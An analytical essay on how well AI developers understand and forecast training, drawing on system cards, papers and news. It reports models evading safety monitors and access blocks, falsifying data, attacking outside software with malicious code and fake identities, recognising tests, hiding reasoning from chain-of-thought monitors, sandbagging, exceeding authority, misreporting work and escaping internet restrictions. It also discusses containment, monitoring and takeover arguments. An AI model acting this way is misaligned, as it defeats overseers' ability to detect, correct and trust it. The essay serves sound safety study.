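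Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set. Random rewards might therefore help Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

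Wu's team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards led to steady improvement on these, but random rewards did not. This supports the contamination explanation, though the new problems were also of a different kind, so whether the model could have memorized them was not the only difference. Shao's results also support it. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 competition by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's data had been collected, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

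Formatting also accounts for some of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much worse when they put questions in its official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement only made up for this drop. In Shao's experiments, even adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the untrained model's score.

Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination explains the gains, because they also saw gains in a Llama model that had been trained on another model's reasoning. But they report that both the original Llama model and the model that produced the reasoning showed contamination on MATH-500, so the gains in the Llama model don't rule contamination out.

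*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. The team used newly generated problems and two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the team trained both versions on both sets with identical random rewards, repeating each combination 16 times.

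| Who wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before, per cent | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. But the best results are misleading. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0 per cent accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, so the other 15 runs hardly improved on average.

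The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23 per cent. The instruction seems to bring out a way of working that random updates sometimes strengthen by chance.

Mao and colleagues define a model's potential for improvement, or "reachability", as the best average performance it can reach with a given kind and amount of training. This is useful to measure, since two OLMo versions that both started at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards. But explaining a gain by saying that the model could reach it would be circular.

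*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) still defends memorisation as the explanation for Qwen. Several causes may contribute, in proportions that may differ between models.

### Which explanations gave developers control

Inoculation prompting gave developers the most control. It was based on an explanation, changed training in a way few people would otherwise have tried, and worked in several settings. Before training, developers can also estimate which prompt will work best, but they still have to find out whether the bad behaviour returns in other contexts.

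The persona explanation gave OpenAI an early warning signal and a way to suppress misalignment in models it had already trained, but it did not let the company predict which harmless-looking dataset would cause trouble next. The goblin audit identified a reward that OpenAI could remove, though too late to help GPT-5.5.

The explanations for random rewards have mostly described earlier runs. None can reliably predict how much a new model will gain, and the same change to clipping had opposite effects in two laboratories. Their practical benefit has been to improve experiments. Shao and Wu both recommend testing training methods on several families of models, and Wu also recommends using problems the models cannot have seen.

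A successful repair is weak evidence for an explanation if it would have worked even if the explanation were wrong. OpenAI's instruction to Codex can suppress mentions of goblins whatever caused them. Wang and colleagues also found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent in a model trained on insecure code, and that a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. A developer could use this repair without knowing anything about personas. The repair may not always be so easy. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly rapid recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again.

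## What do developers show of their own understanding?

Developers publish many measurements of finished models but few forecasts that outsiders can check. Their recent safety documents mostly compare a new model with the previous one, with human experts or with a risk threshold. Some also describe failures that the developer's tests missed, or changes whose cause the developer is still investigating.

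A forecast published before the result is the strongest evidence that a developer understands a training run. A forecast revealed only with the result is weaker evidence. Measurements of a finished model are weaker still, because a developer can carefully measure a result that came as a surprise. Statements of confidence or ignorance are the hardest to check, although the people who make them may know a lot that they can't publish.

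### The pledge of 2023

OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before training large models, and added that "we hope this becomes a common goal in the field". The reason was safety, since a developer that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare for the risks before the model exists.

A forecast registered inside a company can keep its staff honest, but outsiders learn nothing from it until the company publishes it and shows when it was made. Large developers published their best-known forecasts together with the results. DeepMind published its prediction about model size in the same paper as Chinchilla's scores. Meta did the same in 2024 with its forecast of Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge, which it had slightly underestimated. In 2026, Meta called Muse Spark's gains from reinforcement learning predictable but gave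 no forecast made beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't compare any result with a forecast made before training.

Secrecy also makes it harder to score outsiders' predictions. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* revisits predictions of GPT-4's properties made in February 2023, a month before the model's release, using scaling laws and earlier models. Some of them could not be checked because OpenAI had published so little about the model and its training.

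Open projects give outsiders much more evidence to check, so they don't have to trust the developer about what it knew and when. Other researchers can check Marin's registered loss forecasts, including the one that missed, and repeat the fit. With Olmo 3, they can test an explanation by changing one stage of training and running it again. They would have to pay for the computing, and these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

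### Tests of a finished model

The safety policies of the large companies rely mainly on testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A system that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A company could follow these rules without predicting anything, as long as it tested often enough.

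The results appear in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dangerous knowledge, resistance to manipulation, factual errors and obedience to restrictions, among other subjects. For one test, of 322 questions about virology experiments, OpenAI set a threshold of 31 per cent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent if its refusals counted as correct. Readers can't tell from this what score OpenAI had expected.

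Most of the behaviour tests compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model misbehaved, as a percentage. The last result comes from Apollo Research, an outside group.

| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5 | 0 |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access block | 64 | 19 |
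| Attacked a forbidden target planted in a hard cybersecurity task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Falsified data labels in simulated research | 36 | 0.17 |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. It also says it did not create training tasks to match the third test. The improvement is therefore some evidence that Astra learned to respect limits in general, but none of these figures is evidence that OpenAI knew in advance how large the improvement would be.

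Results on one test can also fail to predict results on another. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked outside software projects. It wrote malicious code, invented false identities and made useful contributions to win other programmers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

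The Institute is still investigating whether Astra behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo therefore does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers and users want.

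Anthropic summarises its evidence in a verbal rating of risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic says it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Lowering its confidence was reasonable, but neither rating comes with a probability, so no later event could show whether "very low" had been accurate.

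### A forecast from real conversations

OpenAI did make one numerical forecast about Astra's behaviour, though only after it had the model. It forecast how often Astra would misbehave when OpenAI employees used it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending. When either model issued a command, another model simulated the computer and returned realistic results. A monitor then rated each ending for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

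Level 3 covers acts such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol received 73, so OpenAI estimates that Astra will commit 53 per cent fewer acts of this severity. Because the counts are small, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30 to 69 per cent, if the flags are independent. Astra did, however, search for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

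To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated endings and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57 per cent.

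This forecast is better than a general claim that Astra is safer, because OpenAI already monitors real Codex use and can check the forecast against it. It predicts how a finished model will behave in familiar work, just as the method of Jones and colleagues predicts rare behaviour. A developer can't use it before training, because there is no model yet to write the new endings.

An earlier warning about Astra was much less specific. Before the release, OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and tightened its security. Astra did reach that level, so the precaution was justified, but a forecast that it "might" do so was compatible with either result.

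### A change without a known cause

Astra's system card also describes a change that OpenAI can't yet explain. OpenAI uses monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers. These monitors work less well if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to solve a problem while following an odd rule in its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters.

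When their reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 managed this 1.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. A straight line through those results would give about 30 per cent for the next model, Astra, which managed 60.9 per cent. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, as asked, and still answered a history question correctly.

OpenAI found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, more strongly than in earlier models. It is fairly confident that its grading didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the architecture were not responsible. The control rose together with the model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, but this correlation doesn't show what caused either. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions OpenAI's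 account and suggests that a new technique called recurrent depth may be responsible. Training a similar model without that technique would be a good way to test this.

The change also makes later measurements less trustworthy. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. It has not found that Astra does this without being told to, but developers can't rely on tests to discover what a model can do unless they can rule this out.

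### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deception in the model than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

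The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for new reinforcement learning runs, which suggests it thinks different post-training can fix the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision to pull the model as part of the normal course of business.

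The tests worked, because they found the problem before the public had the model. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI expected, since a planned release date usually depends on test results and the company may have privately thought failure was quite likely. Still, OpenAI had just reported that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both of the things that got worse in the next model. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol had misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra. Anyone who extended that trend would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

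Tests can miss faults as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited trial in which some employees used a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new tests should help with the next model, but OpenAI could write them only after it saw the failures.

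A similar limit applies to a claim in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on "retrospective testing", OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Testing safeguards against a known attack is worth doing, but it's much easier than anticipating the attack.

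In August, OpenAI tried something closer to a forecast of behaviour when it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run to train smaller ones and test how the models behaved, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Developers have long used small runs to predict the loss of larger ones. To predict behaviour the same way, they would need a trend that holds from the small runs to the large one, and the difference between GPT-6 Astra and its intended successor shows how easily such a trend can fail to hold.

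### Arguing that a run is safe to continue

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. The developer has to explain why the test results support the claim that the system is safe, not just list them.

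On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this idea to the training process itself, in a post called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. To continue a run, a developer would have to argue something like the following.

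The training doesn't teach bad habits. The developer has checked the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and its graders penalise attempts to cheat. The developer hides the model's chain of thought from the graders, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing. The developer also measures how often the model recognises tests, and stops training if the rate passes a set limit.

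If the model misbehaves anyway, it can't get out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. The developer has attacked the sandbox with versions of the model from the same training run. It has also attacked every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet.

If containment fails too, someone will notice in time. A live monitor watches the model's actions, alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically. The records go into storage that nobody can edit, so investigators can trust them.

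The second and third arguments require a forecast of the model's capabilities, but not of its goals. Developers need that forecast because a sandbox that contains today's version may not contain next month's. Containment is hard to guarantee. The week before OpenAI published the guidelines, it had paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

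OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim to meet the guidelines. It doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will break and leave a margin, but a developer who can't predict which behaviours the next level of capability will bring doesn't know how large a margin to leave.

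OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a later version of the process. Models move from research to internal use to public release, and must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During training it relies most on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Procedures designed around this uncertainty are more informative about OpenAI's understanding than a general statement of humility would be.

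### What insiders say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows in any precise way why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually accurate. He compared training to growing a plant, in that people control the conditions but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. He argued that developers struggle to predict or rule out harmful behaviour as long as they can't read a model's internal workings.

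Amodei also co-wrote Kaplan's paper on scaling laws. The two positions are consistent, because he can forecast a model's average error without knowing how it arrives at a particular sentence. He had some reason to stress the gap, since the essay is an appeal for research that Anthropic does. But the admission is also awkward for a company to make about its own product, which makes it more credible.

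Three members of the team behind GPT-4.5 described its training in a recorded conversation with Sam Altman in April 2025. They had begun planning about two years before the release and did large trial runs to reduce the risk. They aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, meaning roughly ten times the effective compute, and felt they had achieved this. Their forecasts of loss were accurate, but some of their changes worked better at full scale than they expected, and others worked worse.

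They also started the run with unsolved problems, including a series of rare crashes and errors that seemed to have several causes. Team members voted on the most likely cause, and the real one, a bug in a standard function that adds up numbers, was among the least popular choices. Fixing it stopped all the crashes and errors. Surprises like this are common in large engineering projects and are weak evidence about neural networks in particular. The uneven effects of scale are more relevant, because the team had done trial runs to learn about them. However, the team gave this account from memory after the event and published no list of forecasts and results with it.

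### Are models grown or designed?

Engineers' lack of understanding is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers write the program that adjusts billions of numbers, but nobody chooses the numbers or knows what most of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare reading these numbers to reading a baby's DNA, which wouldn't tell you what the child will think as an adult.

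They then argue that training rewards what a model does, and that many different motives can produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. As a result, people like ice cream and invent sweeteners with no energy in them, which an observer of early humans would have had little chance of predicting. They argue that a very capable AI would likewise pursue strange aims that nobody had chosen, and would leave no room for people.

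Things people grow can be quite predictable, even when the growers don't understand how they work. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and developers forecast loss without a theory. But this doesn't answer the argument about motives, because farmers have seen thousands of similar harvests, while developers training a more capable model than any before it have no comparable model to go by.

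A better reply is that evolution is a poor comparison, because it could not inspect its results, foresee a problem or start again. In a 2025 response to the book, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that developers can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to tempt it, and give detailed feedback on what it does. Astra's results support him, because in tests that OpenAI built after training, the model's better behaviour carried over to situations it had not trained on. But OpenAI, with the same aims, also made GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse, and that supports Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI's tests caught the fault, but a model that recognises tests and can control its visible reasoning might hide a similar fault in future.

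Critics can also object that if nobody can predict what a mind grown by training will want, nobody can be confident that it will want something disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not, just as you can be fairly sure that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will win. They think that very few of the aims a mind could have would be good for people.

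That answer fails because it requires training to pick aims almost at random. Developers choose the data and the rewards with particular behaviour in mind, and they usually get something close to it. The disagreement is over whether that is close enough for systems much more capable than the people who test them. Measurements of current models can't settle this, because these models still fail often enough for developers to find and correct many of the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers would get no second try with a sufficiently capable system.

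### What silence can show

Companies have reasons to keep even excellent forecasts private, so they may have more good ones than the few they publish. A fitted scaling law can help rivals work out how much compute a model used and how efficient its training was. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it kept GPT-4's size and compute secret.

Suppose you think there's an even chance that a company can forecast its models well. Suppose also that companies always stay silent if they can't, and stay silent nine times in ten if they can. If the company says nothing, the chance that it can forecast well falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

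Secrecy is a better reason for withholding some forecasts than others. OpenAI showed its forecast for GPT-4 without revealing the model's compute. A prediction that the next model will exceed its authority in fewer than 1 per cent of test runs would give rivals hardly any technical information. A company has much less to lose by publishing predictions like this, so if it publishes none, that is somewhat stronger evidence that it can't make them. But lawyers might still advise against publishing, since a wrong safety forecast could embarrass the company or end up in court.

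A company could keep a forecast private until release and still prove that it made the forecast before training. It would run the forecast file through a standard program that turns it into a short code, and publish only the code before training starts. After the release, it would publish the file, and anyone could check that the file produces the same code, since changing even one digit of the forecast would produce a different one. If the company did this for every large run, outsiders could also count the forecasts it never published.
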